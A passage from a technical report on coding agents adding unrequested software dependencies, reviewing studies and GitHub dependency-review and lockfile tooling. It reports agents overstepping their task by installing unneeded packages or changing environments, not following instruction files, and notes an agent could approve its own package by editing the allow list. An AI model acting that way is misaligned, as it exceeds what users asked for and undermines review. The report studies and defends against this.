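Singla and colleagues may have counted each moved entry as both a removal and an addition. Even if all 15,700 removals came from moved entries, about 8,300 additions would remain, nearly four times the lower count. This double counting alone therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two counts.

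Both teams have published their code, so someone could run the two programs on the same pull requests and check the disagreements against the complete manifests. For now, 1.3% probably underestimates how often agents add packages, especially in JavaScript projects, and the count of 24,000 edits may well exceed the number of packages agents decided to add.

A later release of AIDev extends to March 2026, but it is a poor basis for a new count. GitHub doesn't supply the file changes for very large pull requests, and Soualhi and Suleiman found that the share of pull requests missing this data rose from zero in January 2025 to 65.64% in March 2026. Of Claude Code's pull requests from June and July 2025 that maintainers had merged by the end of August, 94.5% were missing it. A count based on the remaining pull requests would leave out many of the largest changes, which are the most likely to add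 packages.

### Versions with known vulnerabilities

Singla and colleagues also looked up each added or updated version in a vulnerability database, counting only vulnerabilities that were public before the pull request. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and humans in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A patched version already existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.31% of the humans'. The agents' choices were harder to repair, because reaching a patched version took a major upgrade, which may break existing code, in 36.8% of cases, against 12.9% for humans. However, a larger share of the vulnerabilities that humans introduced were critical (23.3% against 12.0%).

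Removals and updates can also eliminate vulnerabilities. Agents made 826 changes that did so and 924 harmful ones, for a net effect of −98. Humans made 1,975 changes that eliminated vulnerabilities and 659 harmful ones, for a net effect of +1,316.

The lookup used the version written in the manifest. If that version is the minimum of a range, the package manager may have installed a later, patched release, so some of these choices may never have added vulnerable code to a project.

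Singla and colleagues call the human pull requests a "contextual baseline" because nobody knows whether the humans and the agents were working on similar tasks. The net effect on vulnerabilities depends heavily on the task. A developer clearing security warnings will remove many, while an agent building a feature has little occasion to remove any.

The agents' pull requests also come from a wider range of repositories, those with more than 100 stars. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, drew 6,628 human pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, and Singla and colleagues' 6,618 are very probably the same sample with a few missing.

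The two groups also appear to have been doing different work. Humans made 63,785 dependency changes in those 6,618 pull requests, or 9.6 each, while agents made 1.6 each. Singla and colleagues write that agents update versions more often than humans, 25.5% against 15.8%, but these are shares of each group's dependency changes. Per pull request, humans made nearly four times as many updates. If any pull requests from automatic update services such as Dependabot remained in the human sample, they would have raised the human figures, but it isn't known whether any did.

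In a controlled test of how agents come to choose old versions, *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave two agents 60 tasks in six ecosystems and ran each task three times. Every task was built around a popular package, but the prompts never mentioned a dependency. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs in which it used the expected package (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

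GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests, accounts for more than half of these cases. It has no command for adding a component, and both agents wrote version numbers from memory. All 60 of those runs declared outdated versions, such as version 4 of a common component when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version in npm or PyPI, because they mostly used commands that look up the newest release or wrote ranges that allow it. In Maven, a package manager for Java, Opus usually checked the registry first and declared outdated versions in 6 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek checked less often and declared them in 19.

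Versions recalled from training data might also explain why so many of the vulnerable versions in Singla and colleagues' study needed a major upgrade, but neither study tests this.

An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and some of the agents' choices were deliberate. In a project for Java 7, both agents usually picked an old release of the Kotlin language because newer ones no longer support Java 7. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks any outdated version and gives the agent the version to use instead. With it, 39 of 42 outdated runs by Opus and 52 of 54 by DeepSeek ended on the latest release. Such a strict rule also steers agents to the newest release of a package when that release is malicious, as event-stream's was.

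### Additions that the task did not need

Neither AIDev-pop study reports how many additions were unrequested, so neither 1.3% nor 24,000 measures them. Twist and Zhang didn't examine the question, and Singla and colleagues had no record of whether a package was necessary. *AIDev* (2026), which describes the dataset, lists review comments, diffs, linked issues and timelines among the dataset's contents. A linked issue may state what somebody wanted, but the list doesn't include the instructions users typed to the agent.

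In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) judged whether packages were needed. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 tasks in each of four languages. Each task, such as analysing a table of data or encrypting a file, required a complete new project. Beforehand, they marked the tasks that a programmer could solve with the language's standard library alone. Claude Code declared at least one outside package in 91.8% of these, averaged over the four languages, with a rate of 100% in C++ and at least 84% in each of the others. Codex added packages much less often in Python and JavaScript, but still did so in more than half of the marked C++ tasks.

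These rates probably overstate how often agents add unneeded packages in ordinary work. The prompt asked for a dependency file listing every direct and transitive package at an exact version, which may have led agents to think they should include some. Vangala and Malik regard such a detailed prompt as the agents' best case and the error rates as lower bounds, which is plausible for missing packages but doubtful for unneeded ones. The agents also started from nothing, so they had no existing packages to reuse. Counting a package as unneeded whenever the standard library can do the same job is also strict, since a programmer may reasonably prefer a well-tested package to fifty lines of new code.

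Vangala and Malik also recorded which package files each finished program opened when it ran. About 5% of the packages that agents declared in Python and Java were never loaded, compared with about 49% in JavaScript. The method doesn't work well for C++, where many libraries are compiled into the program, leaving no separate file to open. A package would also count as unloaded if only an untested part of the program needed it.

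In both Python and JavaScript, Claude added packages to most of the tasks that required none. A check for unused packages would have caught very few of these additions, because on average Claude's programs loaded 99% of the packages it declared in Python and 93% in JavaScript.

Claude's choices also varied from run to run. Vangala and Malik ran it three times on every task, and it never declared the same set of packages all three times. Across the three runs, it declared between five and six different packages for a typical task, and the runs hardly ever had one in common. A single run is therefore a poor guide to which packages an agent will add. The variation doesn't prove that a task needed none of the packages that differed, since different packages can serve the same purpose.

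Sharma and colleagues' test shows that agents sometimes do without a package even when the task is well suited to one. Opus finished 34 of its 180 unassisted runs without declaring the expected package, and DeepSeek 40. Results varied widely by ecosystem. Opus declared the expected package in all 30 Go runs and all 30 Maven runs, but in only 9 of 30 npm runs. The tasks came from each registry's most downloaded packages, so these numbers are better evidence of whether agents choose a popular package than of whether they add unneeded ones.

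### Whether agents follow an instruction not to add packages

Many projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, an obvious place for a rule against new packages. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents follow such files in real projects. The study covered 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits that agents made while the files were in force. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a small program to check each one, and 2,053 instructions had both a usable program and at least one relevant commit.

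On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. Part of this split comes from small samples, since half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer. It persisted when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five. The checking programs are a more serious weakness, because only 71.3% of the 94 that one researcher inspected correctly tested what the instruction required.

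None of the study's 19 instruction categories covers dependencies, so it gives no rate for rules against new packages. A flat ban would suit the method well, because a program can compare the manifest before and after a commit. "Ask before adding a package" would be much harder to check, because the files don't show whether the agent asked. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would include tasks with an explicit ban, but they haven't yet reported results from it.

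One of the 11 metrics in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring unrequested additions. It is the share of runs in which an agent made unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages or altering system settings. These installs may not appear in any manifest, and the metric also counts changes unrelated to packages. A language model judged each run from its logs and agreed with human annotators in 92.5% of 200 cases. However, most runs had no violation, so a judge that never reported one would also agree most of the time.

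When the task was only to run or test a function, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unnecessary changes in 28% of runs. The open-source agent OpenHands did so in 53% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in 3.5% with a smaller Qwen model. The software around the model also mattered, as another open-source agent, smolagents, did so in 11% of runs with the same Gemini model. All of these are 2025 models, so the rates may be quite different now.

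Do and colleagues then added written rules to the prompt, telling agents to inspect the relevant files and stay within the task. Across all tasks, the rate of unnecessary environment changes fell from 26.2% to 17.6% for OpenHands but rose from 6.5% to 8.3% for smolagents. Qu and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they stated the permitted scope in prompts to Claude Code, but the two experiments used different agents, tasks and definitions. Do and colleagues' rules were also general, and a specific rule, such as a ban on new packages, may well be easier to follow.

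## What dependency review tools report and what they leave out

Several tools diff the dependencies in every pull request and act on the result. The main example is GitHub's dependency review, which is available for all public repositories. According to GitHub's *Dependency review*, it is meant to catch insecure dependencies before they enter a project. It works well for that, but it would pass the date-parsing pull request from the worked example, in which an agent installed package-b although package-a could already do the job.

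### From the files to a list of changes

For each repository, GitHub maintains a dependency graph, which records the packages the repository uses. GitHub's *How the dependency graph recognizes dependencies* describes the basic method as static analysis, reading the manifests and lockfiles without running anything. This finds transitive dependencies only if a file lists them, so GitHub recommends committing a lockfile. In GitHub's example project, package.json lists package-a, package-b and package-t, and package-lock.json adds exact versions as well as package-c and package-d.

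A program can request the differences between any two commits from this endpoint (an address for queries):

```
GET /repos/{owner}/{repo}/dependency-graph/compare/{base}...{head}
```

GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about which commit is used as the base. *REST API endpoints for dependency review* states that the endpoint finds an appropriate merge base, but *Dependency review* describes a comparison with the latest commit on the target branch. Comparing with the latest commit could cause colleagues' later changes to be attributed to an agent. A program can avoid this by finding the merge base itself and passing that commit as the base.

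The endpoint returns a list of records. For package-b's entry in the lockfile, the record would look like this:

```
{
  "change_type": "added",
  "manifest": "package-lock.json",
  "ecosystem": "npm",
  "name": "package-b",
  "version": "4.0.2",
  "package_url": "pkg:npm/package-b@4.0.2",
  "license": "MIT",
  "source_repository_url": null,
  "scope": "runtime",
  "vulnerabilities": []
}
```

The `manifest` field holds the path of the file the change came from, which may be a lockfile. The last field lists the package's known vulnerabilities, if any, with a severity, a summary and an identifier in GitHub's security advisory database for each.

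An upgrade appears as two records. GitHub's sample response lists the upgrade of the helmet package from 4.6.0 to 5.0.0 as one "removed" record and one "added" record. The example pull request should therefore produce five records: one for package-b in package.json, and four in package-lock.json for package-b, package-c, and the old and new versions of package-d. Four of the five have the type "added", although the project gained only two packages, so a program has to pair up the records before counting new packages.

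The records also don't show whether a dependency is direct. Rust Digger's *DependencyGraphDiffInner*, a reference page for code that reads these records, lists ten fields, none of which indicates this. GitHub does have the information, and its *Dependency graph* page documents a separate query interface with a "relationship" field that is still in public preview. For npm projects, the `manifest` field is enough to identify direct dependencies, because anything in package.json is direct. It isn't enough for Go, because go.mod lists both direct and indirect dependencies.

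Anyone can query the endpoint for public repositories without logging in. Researchers could use it to recount, from parsed files, the packages that agents added in AIDev-pop, at least where GitHub still has the commits.

### How the action passes or fails a pull request

On GitHub, a reviewer can open the list of dependency changes from the "Files changed" tab. For a specific version of a package, GitHub shows the release's age, the number of projects that depend on it and its licence, if known. Packages with known vulnerabilities come first, and the rest follow in alphabetical order. An unrequested package would be easy to spot in a list of three changes, but much harder to spot in a lockfile with hundreds.

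To make the check automatic, a project can run GitHub's *dependency-review-action* (2022), a program that queries the endpoint for each pull request and then passes or fails it. These are the main settings in version 5, the current one:

| Setting | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `fail-on-severity` | Fails on known vulnerabilities of this severity or higher | low |
| `fail-on-scopes` | Limits those failures to packages with these uses | runtime |
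| `allow-licenses` | Fails on any licence not in the list | none |
| `deny-licenses` | Fails on any licence in the list (deprecated) | none |
| `deny-packages` | Fails on the listed packages, or on exact versions of them | empty |
| `deny-groups` | Fails on every package in a namespace, such as @asyncapi | empty |
| `warn-only` | Reports vulnerabilities as warnings and passes | false |

With these defaults, a pull request fails only if it introduces a known vulnerability in a runtime package. The licence check is on, but it has nothing to compare licences against until someone supplies a list. Even then, if the action can't detect a package's licence, it reports the package but doesn't fail. The default scope suits coding agents poorly, because they mostly add packages for testing and developer tooling. Adding `development` to `fail-on-scopes` fixes this.

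A failed check also doesn't prevent merging unless the repository's owner requires the check to pass. Organisations can require this for all their repositories at once.

Package-b passes the vulnerability check if it has no known vulnerability, and a licence list won't stop it if its licence is a common one such as MIT. `deny-packages` blocks it only if somebody has already listed it, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might install. The action has no setting for a list of approved packages. Despite its name, `allow-dependencies-licenses` only exempts packages from the licence check.

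Only 2.46% of the package versions that agents chose in Singla and colleagues' data had a known vulnerability, so even a perfect check for known vulnerabilities would have passed more than 97% of them, whether or not anyone had asked for the package.

### Packages found only during a build

Static analysis leaves gaps in ecosystems where the package manager works out transitive dependencies during the build and doesn't record them in a file. Java's Maven, for example, names the direct dependencies in its manifest, pom.xml, but has no lockfile of its own. GitHub's *Creating a more comprehensive dependency graph with build time detection* gives such gaps as the reason for the dependency submission API, which lets a build upload a list of the packages it used.

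GitHub calls each upload a snapshot. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for dependency submission*, a snapshot identifies a commit, the program that found the packages (the detector) and the job that ran it (the correlator). It lists the packages under each manifest and can mark each package as direct or indirect and as runtime or development. GitHub's *Using the dependency submission API* lists ready-made actions for Maven, Gradle, Go and several other ecosystems. GitHub can also create snapshots itself for some ecosystems.

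When several sources describe the same manifest, GitHub uses the one it considers most complete. It prefers snapshots that users submit, then those from two of its own services, then static analysis. If users submit snapshots from different detectors, GitHub sorts them alphabetically by correlator and takes the first. Renaming a build job could therefore change which snapshot GitHub uses, and packages might seem to be added or removed when no dependency had changed.

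A more common problem is that one side of the comparison has fewer snapshots than the other. A build takes time, so the review can start before the head's snapshot arrives. If the base has a snapshot but the head doesn't, packages found only during the build can seem to have been removed, and a vulnerable package that the agent's change added may not appear at all, so the check passes. If only the head has a snapshot, long-standing packages can look new. The endpoint reports missing snapshots in the `x-github-dependency-graph-snapshot-warnings` response header.

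GitHub's preferred solution is to put the submission and the review in one workflow, so that the submission always finishes first. If they have to run separately, the review can wait:

```
- uses: actions/dependency-review-action@v5
  with:
    retry-on-snapshot-warnings: true
    retry-on-snapshot-warnings-timeout: 300
```

The first setting is off by default. When it is on, the action retries every 10 seconds until the timeout, which is 120 seconds unless the project changes it. GitHub advises setting the timeout slightly above the slowest submission's usual running time, so 300 seconds would suit one that takes a little under five minutes.

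Waiting for the snapshot doesn't always work. In *retry-on-snapshot-warnings*, the developer felickz reported a case from December 2023 in which the snapshot arrived while the review was waiting for it. None of the retries found it, and after 4 minutes and 37 seconds the action stopped retrying and continued. A later rerun found the snapshot. Another user added a package with a known vulnerability and ran the review three times in a row with a ten-minute timeout. All three runs timed out and reported no vulnerability, yet the pull request had a green tick. The review began to detect the package perhaps half an hour later.

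GitHub seems to have deliberately chosen to continue after a timeout, since its *Dr Snaps launch PR*, which introduced the retries, includes an edit titled "proceed even if warnings". The current list of settings still has no option to fail on a timeout. A project that wants one can query the endpoint directly and block the pull request while the warning header is not empty.

Retries also can't help if no snapshot will be submitted. GitHub's sample workflow for Go submits one only after a push to the main branch, so a project that copied it unchanged would never have a snapshot from that workflow for an agent's branch.

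Missing snapshots matter less for detecting unrequested additions than for detecting vulnerabilities. An agent that adds a Maven package normally has to name it in pom.xml, which static analysis can read. The snapshot mostly adds that package's transitive dependencies.

### Tools with other checks

The simplest alternative is to show reviewers the whole dependency diff. *git pkgs actions* (2026) describes an action that posts a comment on the pull request listing every dependency added, removed or changed, and updates it after later pushes. Separate actions check vulnerabilities and licences. Without a severity threshold, the vulnerability check reports its findings but doesn't block the merge. The comment would list package-b, and a reviewer who knew the project might ask why it was there.

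e18e, a community of JavaScript developers, offers action-dependency-diff, which looks at what a change does to the size and condition of the dependency tree. It reads lockfiles from npm, Yarn, pnpm and Bun and comments on the pull request. By default, it warns about a significant increase in the number of packages (the threshold is 10) or in their installed size (100,000 bytes). It also reports packages installed in more than one version.

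The action also checks provenance, a verifiable record of where and how a package was built. It uses three trust levels. The highest is for packages that have provenance and come from a trusted publisher, an automated release process that the registry recognises. The middle level is for packages with provenance alone, and the lowest is for those with neither. The action flags any package whose level is lower in the head than in the base. This is useful for upgrades, but a newly added package has no earlier level to compare with.

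The action's replacement check comes closest to testing whether a new package is needed. It compares new packages with community lists of modules that have a recommended alternative, such as a feature now built into JavaScript. If package-b were on one of those lists, the comment would suggest the alternative. But the lists are the same for every project, so they don't reflect that this one already uses package-a. The number of packages doesn't help much either, since package-b and package-c together are well below the default threshold.

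*Maven-Lockfile* (Schmid, Lundell and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates lockfiles for Maven projects, since Maven has no lockfile of its own. If a pull request changes pom.xml or the lockfile, the tool's GitHub action generates a new lockfile and commits it to the pull request. Otherwise it validates the existing lockfile and fails the build if the lockfile is wrong. Validation covers the version and fingerprint of every direct and transitive dependency. To test the tool, Schmid and colleagues unpacked and repackaged the archive of gson, a widely used Java library. This changed only some timestamps in the archive, and the project's own tests still passed, but the tool reported a changed fingerprint.

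This protects a project from altered packages but does not stop unrequested ones. When an agent adds a package to pom.xml, the action records that package and everything it needs in the lockfile, including transitive packages that a reader of pom.xml would not see.

Debricked, a commercial service, lets an organisation write its own rules. *Allow and deny lists for dependencies* describes lists of accepted and blocked packages, which have no effect until a rule refers to them. An example rule in *Create and manage dependency allow and deny lists* marks a repository as non-compliant if it has a dependency that is not on the allow list. The organisation chooses the action, so a rule with the same condition could fail a check instead.

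In Debricked, a list entry that gives only a name, such as `lodash`, covers every version and every package manager. Approving a Python package this way would also approve any npm package of the same name. A package URL avoids this, but Debricked matches it to one exact version, so the next release would need a new entry.

| Tool | What it checks | Result for a safe, well-licensed, unrequested package |
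|---|---|---|
| GitHub's action | Vulnerabilities, licences, banned packages | Passes |
| *git pkgs actions* | Lists all changes, with optional vulnerability and licence checks | Appears in a comment and passes |
| e18e's action | Growth, duplicates, loss of provenance, known replacements | Gets a warning only if it crosses a threshold or has a listed replacement |
| Schmid and colleagues' action | Whether the lockfile is correct | Goes into the new lockfile |
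| Debricked | Whatever rules the organisation writes | Fails if a rule requires approval and the package has none |

None of these tools uses the task as input. All but Debricked evaluate the package or the files, and Debricked's allow list records what an organisation accepts in general, which may be largely unrelated to what a user wanted from an agent for a particular task.

### A rule for new direct dependencies

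An approved list is still the easiest way to catch packages like package-b, and a project can build one on GitHub's records. For npm, the rule is:

```
changes  = records from compare(base, head) whose manifest is a package.json
added    = names in changes with change_type "added"
removed  = names in changes with change_type "removed"
approved = the approved list, as it stood in the base

fail if added \ removed \ approved is not empty
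```

Limiting the records to package.json leaves out transitive packages. Subtracting the removed names leaves out upgrades and packages that moved between sub-projects. In the example, `added` contains only package-b, `removed` is empty, and the pull request fails unless package-b is on the list. A project can get the records from the action's `dependency-changes` output, which is limited to one megabyte, or directly from the endpoint.

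The list has to come from the base, because an agent could otherwise approve its own package by adding it to the list in the same pull request. The workflow that runs the rule has to come from the base too. Keeping both in a repository that the agent can't edit is safer. GitHub's action can already load its own settings from a file in another repository.

The rule will raise many false alarms, failing pull requests over packages that the task requested or needed. With an empty list, it would have failed the 1.3% of pull requests in which Twist and Zhang found a new package. Maintainers merged 57% of those. If merging meant that they approved of the packages, at least 57% of the failures would have been false alarms. But merging is weak evidence of approval, and 1.3% is probably an underestimate.

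A longer list reduces the number of alarms, but slowly. If all the repositories in that study had shared one list that started empty, and somebody had approved each package the first time it came up, the rule would still have flagged 1,119 of the 2,128 additions (53%), one for each different package. Starting with a few hundred popular packages would help, as would treating new projects separately, because each new project triggers an alarm for every unlisted package it adds.

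Approving more packages also lets more unrequested ones through. Suppose agents add 100 packages, 80 requested and 20 unrequested, and the list contains 56 of the requested packages and 10 of the unrequested ones. The rule then raises 34 alarms, 24 of them false, and misses half of the unrequested additions. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published measurements of such a rule on agents' pull requests. But the misses are hard to avoid, because agents tend to choose popular packages, which an organisation is most likely to have approved. If package-b is a well-known date library, it may well be on the list.

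If a rule only requires a person to approve the package, a false alarm takes a minute or two to review and leaves a record that somebody accepted the new dependency. In training there is usually no reviewer, so the agent would lose reward for installing a package that the user had asked for by name.

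## Telling lockfile churn from a real addition

A rule that reads only package.json ignores the lockfile, where most of the changed lines usually are. Some of those lines record packages pulled in by the agent's addition, and others are churn. In the date-parsing example, comparing the files could not show why package-d went from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3. To explain a change like that, a reviewer needs to know when package managers rewrite their lockfiles, and often has to rerun the package manager.

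### When package managers rewrite a lockfile

Gamage and colleagues compared seven package managers by reading their source code and documentation and trying them on sample projects. They also looked for lockfiles in 4,859 established GitHub projects created between 2019 and 2024. The table gives their findings, except for Cargo's entries in the second and third columns, which are based on Cargo's own documentation.

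| Package manager | Keeps locked versions by default | If manifest and lockfile disagree | Records hashes | Records download source | Projects with a committed lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | yes | updates the lockfile (`npm ci` fails instead) | yes | yes | 53% |
| pnpm | yes | updates the lockfile (fails with `--frozen-lockfile`) | yes | no | 36% |
| Cargo | yes | updates the lockfile (fails with `--locked`) | yes | yes | 70.9% |
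| Poetry | yes | fails | yes | no | 83.8% |
| Pipenv | no | updates the lockfile (fails with `--deploy`) | yes | no | 86.2% |
| Gradle | yes, if a lockfile exists | fails | no | no | 0.9% |
| Go | yes | fails | yes, in go.sum | yes | 99.7% |

The npm and pnpm percentages are shares of the same 1,916 JavaScript projects.

According to Cargo's *Dependency Resolution*, Cargo keeps the versions in Cargo.lock "if it can" after the first build, and chooses new ones when a developer changes the requirements in Cargo.toml. Gamage and colleagues instead say that Cargo and Pipenv both ignore the lockfile when they choose versions during a build or install, and then silently update it. Their mistake about Cargo may come from `cargo install`, which installs a finished Rust program and, according to Cargo's *Frequently Asked Questions*, takes the latest dependencies unless the user adds `--locked`.

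Cargo keeps the versions recorded in its lockfile from one build to the next, so a changed version is useful evidence. If no manifest edit explains the change, it usually means that someone ran `cargo update` or deleted the lockfile.

A package manager that keeps locked versions can still rewrite the lockfile during ordinary work. If a colleague edited package.json without updating the lockfile, the agent's first `npm install` will update it, and the changes will appear in the agent's pull request. According to Astral's *Locking and syncing*, the company's Python package manager, uv, updates its lockfile during `uv sync` and `uv run`, so an agent that uses `uv run` only to start the tests may also change the lockfile.

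### What causes churn

The excerpts below leave out fields that don't bear on the change, and names such as package-p are invented.

The most common kind of churn is probably version drift, in which a transitive package moves to a newer release that its declared range already allowed, as package-d may have done. Drift usually needs a trigger. Astral's *Resolution* states that uv leaves a locked version alone unless the project now requires an incompatible one or the user asks for an upgrade. `cargo update`, run without options, tries to update every package in the lockfile. Deleting the lockfile has a similar effect, because the package manager then chooses every version again. One developer told Gamage and colleagues that people mostly deal with npm cache problems by deleting both the lockfile and node_modules, and an agent with a failing install may well do the same.

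A new package may need a later version of a transitive dependency the project already has. That upgrade is a consequence of the addition, not drift.

**Format changes** can rewrite the whole file. npm numbers its lockfile formats: npm 5 and 6 wrote format 1, npm 7 and 8 wrote format 2, and npm 9 and later write format 3. Format 1 lists packages under `dependencies` and format 3 lists them under `packages`, so a conversion looks like this:

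```
-  "lockfileVersion": 1,
+  "lockfileVersion": 3,
   "requires": true,
-  "dependencies": {
-    "package-a": {
+  "packages": {
+    "node_modules/package-a": {
       "version": "2.3.0",
```

A lockfile diff can show a new entry for every package even when no version has changed. One cause is reformatting. npm copies the indentation and line endings of package.json into the lockfile, so an agent that reformats the manifest can change every line of both files.

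**Platform variants** are packages that work on only one operating system or processor type. Packages with compiled code often publish one variant per platform and declare them all as optional. According to a WordPress issue ticket, when a developer on Linux installed chokidar with npm 5 or 6, npm left out its optional package fsevents, which is useful only on a Mac. The next person to install the project on a Mac got a different lockfile.

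A more recent fault added entries instead of dropping them. npm's *fix(arborist): skip lockfile entries for optional deps with incomplete manifests* (2026) gives this example:

```
"node_modules/@esbuild/aix-ppc64": {
  "optional": true
}
```

npm 11 looks up the variants for every platform, which npm 10 did not do. Some companies put a proxy registry between their developers and the public one, and a proxy that had never stored a variant returned incomplete information about it. npm 11 then wrote an entry with no version, address or hash. The developer who fixed the fault found 46 such entries in a test with Microsoft's Azure Artifacts, and `npm ci` failed on lockfiles that had them. A program that reads such a file should report the entry as incomplete, because an empty version could otherwise look like a removal or a new package.

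Cargo and uv avoid much of this by choosing versions for all platforms at once. The lockfile is then the same on every machine, but it can contain packages that most machines never install. uv may also list one package several times. Astral's documentation shows uv locking three versions of numpy, each for different Python versions, in a project that supports Python 3.8 and later.

**Registry addresses** change when a project switches registries or corrects old entries. For a few months in 2018 the npm registry returned addresses that began with http, the unencrypted protocol, and lockfiles kept them. Nison (2019), in *Recommended security update*, asked users of the package manager Yarn to replace every one:

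```
 package-a@^2.1.0:
   version "2.3.0"
-  resolved "http://registry.yarnpkg.com/package-a/-/package-a-2.3.0.tgz#..."
+  resolved "https://registry.yarnpkg.com/package-a/-/package-a-2.3.0.tgz#..."
```

This can change the address of hundreds of packages, and it makes the project safer. Yarn's registry is another name for npm's, so switching between the two addresses is also harmless. In npm lockfiles, registry.npmjs.org stands for whichever registry the user has configured, so the address in the file is not always where the package came from.

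**Metadata** comes and goes with the version of the tool. In Astral's *Force newest lock file format (revision = 3, upload-time=...)* (2025), a user of uv reports that older versions delete the upload times that newer versions write:

```
-    { url = "...", hash = "sha256:...", size = 48120, upload-time = "2025-06-02T09:14:00Z" },
+    { url = "...", hash = "sha256:...", size = 48120 },
```

On that user's team, the contents of uv.lock depended on whose computer had last added a library. npm lockfiles also contain each package's licence and funding details, which npm may fill in when it rewrites an old file. Poetry's lockfile includes a hash of the manifest's content, so editing the manifest can change that line even if no locked package changes.

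**Deduplication** merges two copies of a package into one. Cargo's documentation gives an example in which one package requires rand 0.7 and another accepts any version from 0.6 up. Cargo gives the first package 0.7.3 and the second 0.8.5, although 0.7.3 would suit both. A developer can merge them with `cargo update --precise`:

```
 name = "package-p"
 dependencies = [
- "rand 0.7.3",
+ "rand",
 ]
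 ...
 name = "package-q"
 dependencies = [
- "rand 0.8.5",
+ "rand",
 ]
 ...
-[[package]]
-name = "rand"
-version = "0.8.5"
```

Cargo writes a version next to a dependency's name only when the lockfile contains more than one version of that dependency, as Gamage and colleagues note. If the lockfile goes from two versions of rand to one, the entry for a package that uses rand can change even though the package uses the same version as before. Entries for packages that use rand also change if an agent adds a package that needs a second version of it. npm identifies each entry by folder, so moving a package from `node_modules/package-p/node_modules/package-r` to `node_modules/package-r` looks like a removal and an addition.

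**Merge repairs** follow when two branches have both changed the lockfile and Git can't combine them. Git leaves both versions in the file:

```
<<<<<<< HEAD
      "version": "3.1.0",
=======
      "version": "3.2.0",
>>>>>>> main
```

npm advises developers to fix any conflicts in package.json by hand and then run `npm install` again, which repairs the lockfile. Cargo has similar advice: discard one side's changes, run a command such as `cargo check`, and repeat any `cargo update` from the branch. A repeated update can choose newer versions than the original did. People who edit the conflict by hand instead may leave an entry that no package needs any more.

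### Separating churn from additions

The separation starts with cheap comparisons and runs the package manager only after them.

1. Strip the fields that don't identify a package. For npm, this means dropping the folder, licence, funding and similar details, and reducing the download address to the registry it belongs to. The hashes go into a separate list for a later check.
2. Compare the sets of name, version and source in base and head. Format changes, added metadata and moves between folders disappear here, because none of them changes these three values.
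3. Trace each new package through the dependency graph to a changed manifest entry.
4. Run the regeneration test, which rebuilds the lockfile from the base lockfile and the head manifest.
5. Inspect whatever the rebuilt lockfile doesn't contain.

#### Tracing a package to the manifest

The dependency graph has an arrow from each package to the packages it needs. Tracing follows the arrows backwards:

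```
function direct_causes(p):
    reached = {p}
    repeat until reached stops growing:
        add every package that depends on a member of reached
    return the members of reached that the manifest declares
```

If the result for a new package includes a dependency that the agent added or changed in the manifest, the package has a likely explanation. Cargo can do the tracing itself. For the package rand, its documentation gives this command:

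```
cargo tree --workspace --target all --all-features --invert rand
```

The `--target all` and `--all-features` options are important because Cargo.lock covers every platform and optional feature. Without them, the command could fail to show why a package needed only on Windows is in the lockfile.

npm, pnpm, Poetry and Cargo record each package's own dependencies in the lockfile, so a program can build the graph from that file. Pipenv, Gradle and Go write a flat list, and the program has to get the graph from the package manager or the registry.

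A trace doesn't always identify the cause. Suppose package-u is new, and both package-b and the upgraded package-d need it. Then package-u has one path to the agent's addition and another to the test runner, and the graph can't show which brought it in. The dependency lists in a submitted lockfile could also be wrong, since anyone can edit the file. And a package with a clear path to a requested addition may still be dangerous, as in the PromptMink campaign, where a transitive package carried the malware.

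#### Rebuilding the lockfile

Some maintainers already regenerate lockfiles by hand to check pull requests. In Gamage and colleagues' interviews, both Rust developers who commit lockfiles do this when a pull request changes the dependencies. One recreates the contributor's edit to Cargo.toml and checks that the lockfile changes in exactly the same way. The other downloads the contributor's version and runs `cargo update`, partly in case the contributor has slipped in something malicious.

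The first method is the regeneration test. The second is likely to produce false alarms because `cargo update` moves every package it can to a newer version. If a suitable version of any dependency has been released since the contributor's last update, the lockfile will change for reasons unrelated to the pull request.

For npm, the test takes two commands, run in a copy of the head:

```
git restore --source=<base commit> package-lock.json
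npx npm@<version> install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts --before=<time>
```

The first restores the base lockfile and keeps the head's package.json. The second updates the lockfile without installing packages, using only releases available at the given time. uv's equivalent of `--before` is `--exclude-newer`.

The npm version should match the one the agent used, because two resolvers can produce different results from the same requirements. In an example from Astral's documentation, a project needs foo and bar, each of which has versions 1.0.0 and 2.0.0. Foo 2.0.0 works only with lib 2.0.0, and bar 2.0.0 works only with lib 1.0.0, so the project can't have both. A resolver may choose foo 2.0.0 with bar 1.0.0, or foo 1.0.0 with bar 2.0.0, and both choices are valid.

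The agent's command log is the best evidence of which package manager version it used. The lockfile's format number only narrows the choice, since format 3 could come from npm 9 or anything later. Schmid and colleagues found version mismatches when they checked ten old releases of their Maven lockfile tool against the lockfiles stored with them. Three needed an earlier version of the tool than the release itself, because newer versions had added fields that made the old files invalid. Stripping metadata removes some of these mismatches, but not those in which the two versions choose different packages.

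The test should run on an isolated machine because it can execute a package's code even though it doesn't install anything. Some Python packages don't publish their dependencies in a readable form, so uv has to build them to find out what they need, which can mean running their setup.py. If the agent has added a malicious package, this could run the malicious code.

#### Defining the remainder

Let L_b and L_h be the sets of name, version and source in the base and head lockfiles, and let M_b and M_h be the base and head manifests. Rebuild(L, M) is the set of entries that the package manager writes when it starts from lockfile L and manifest M. Then:

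```
remainder   = L_h \ rebuild(L_b, M_h)
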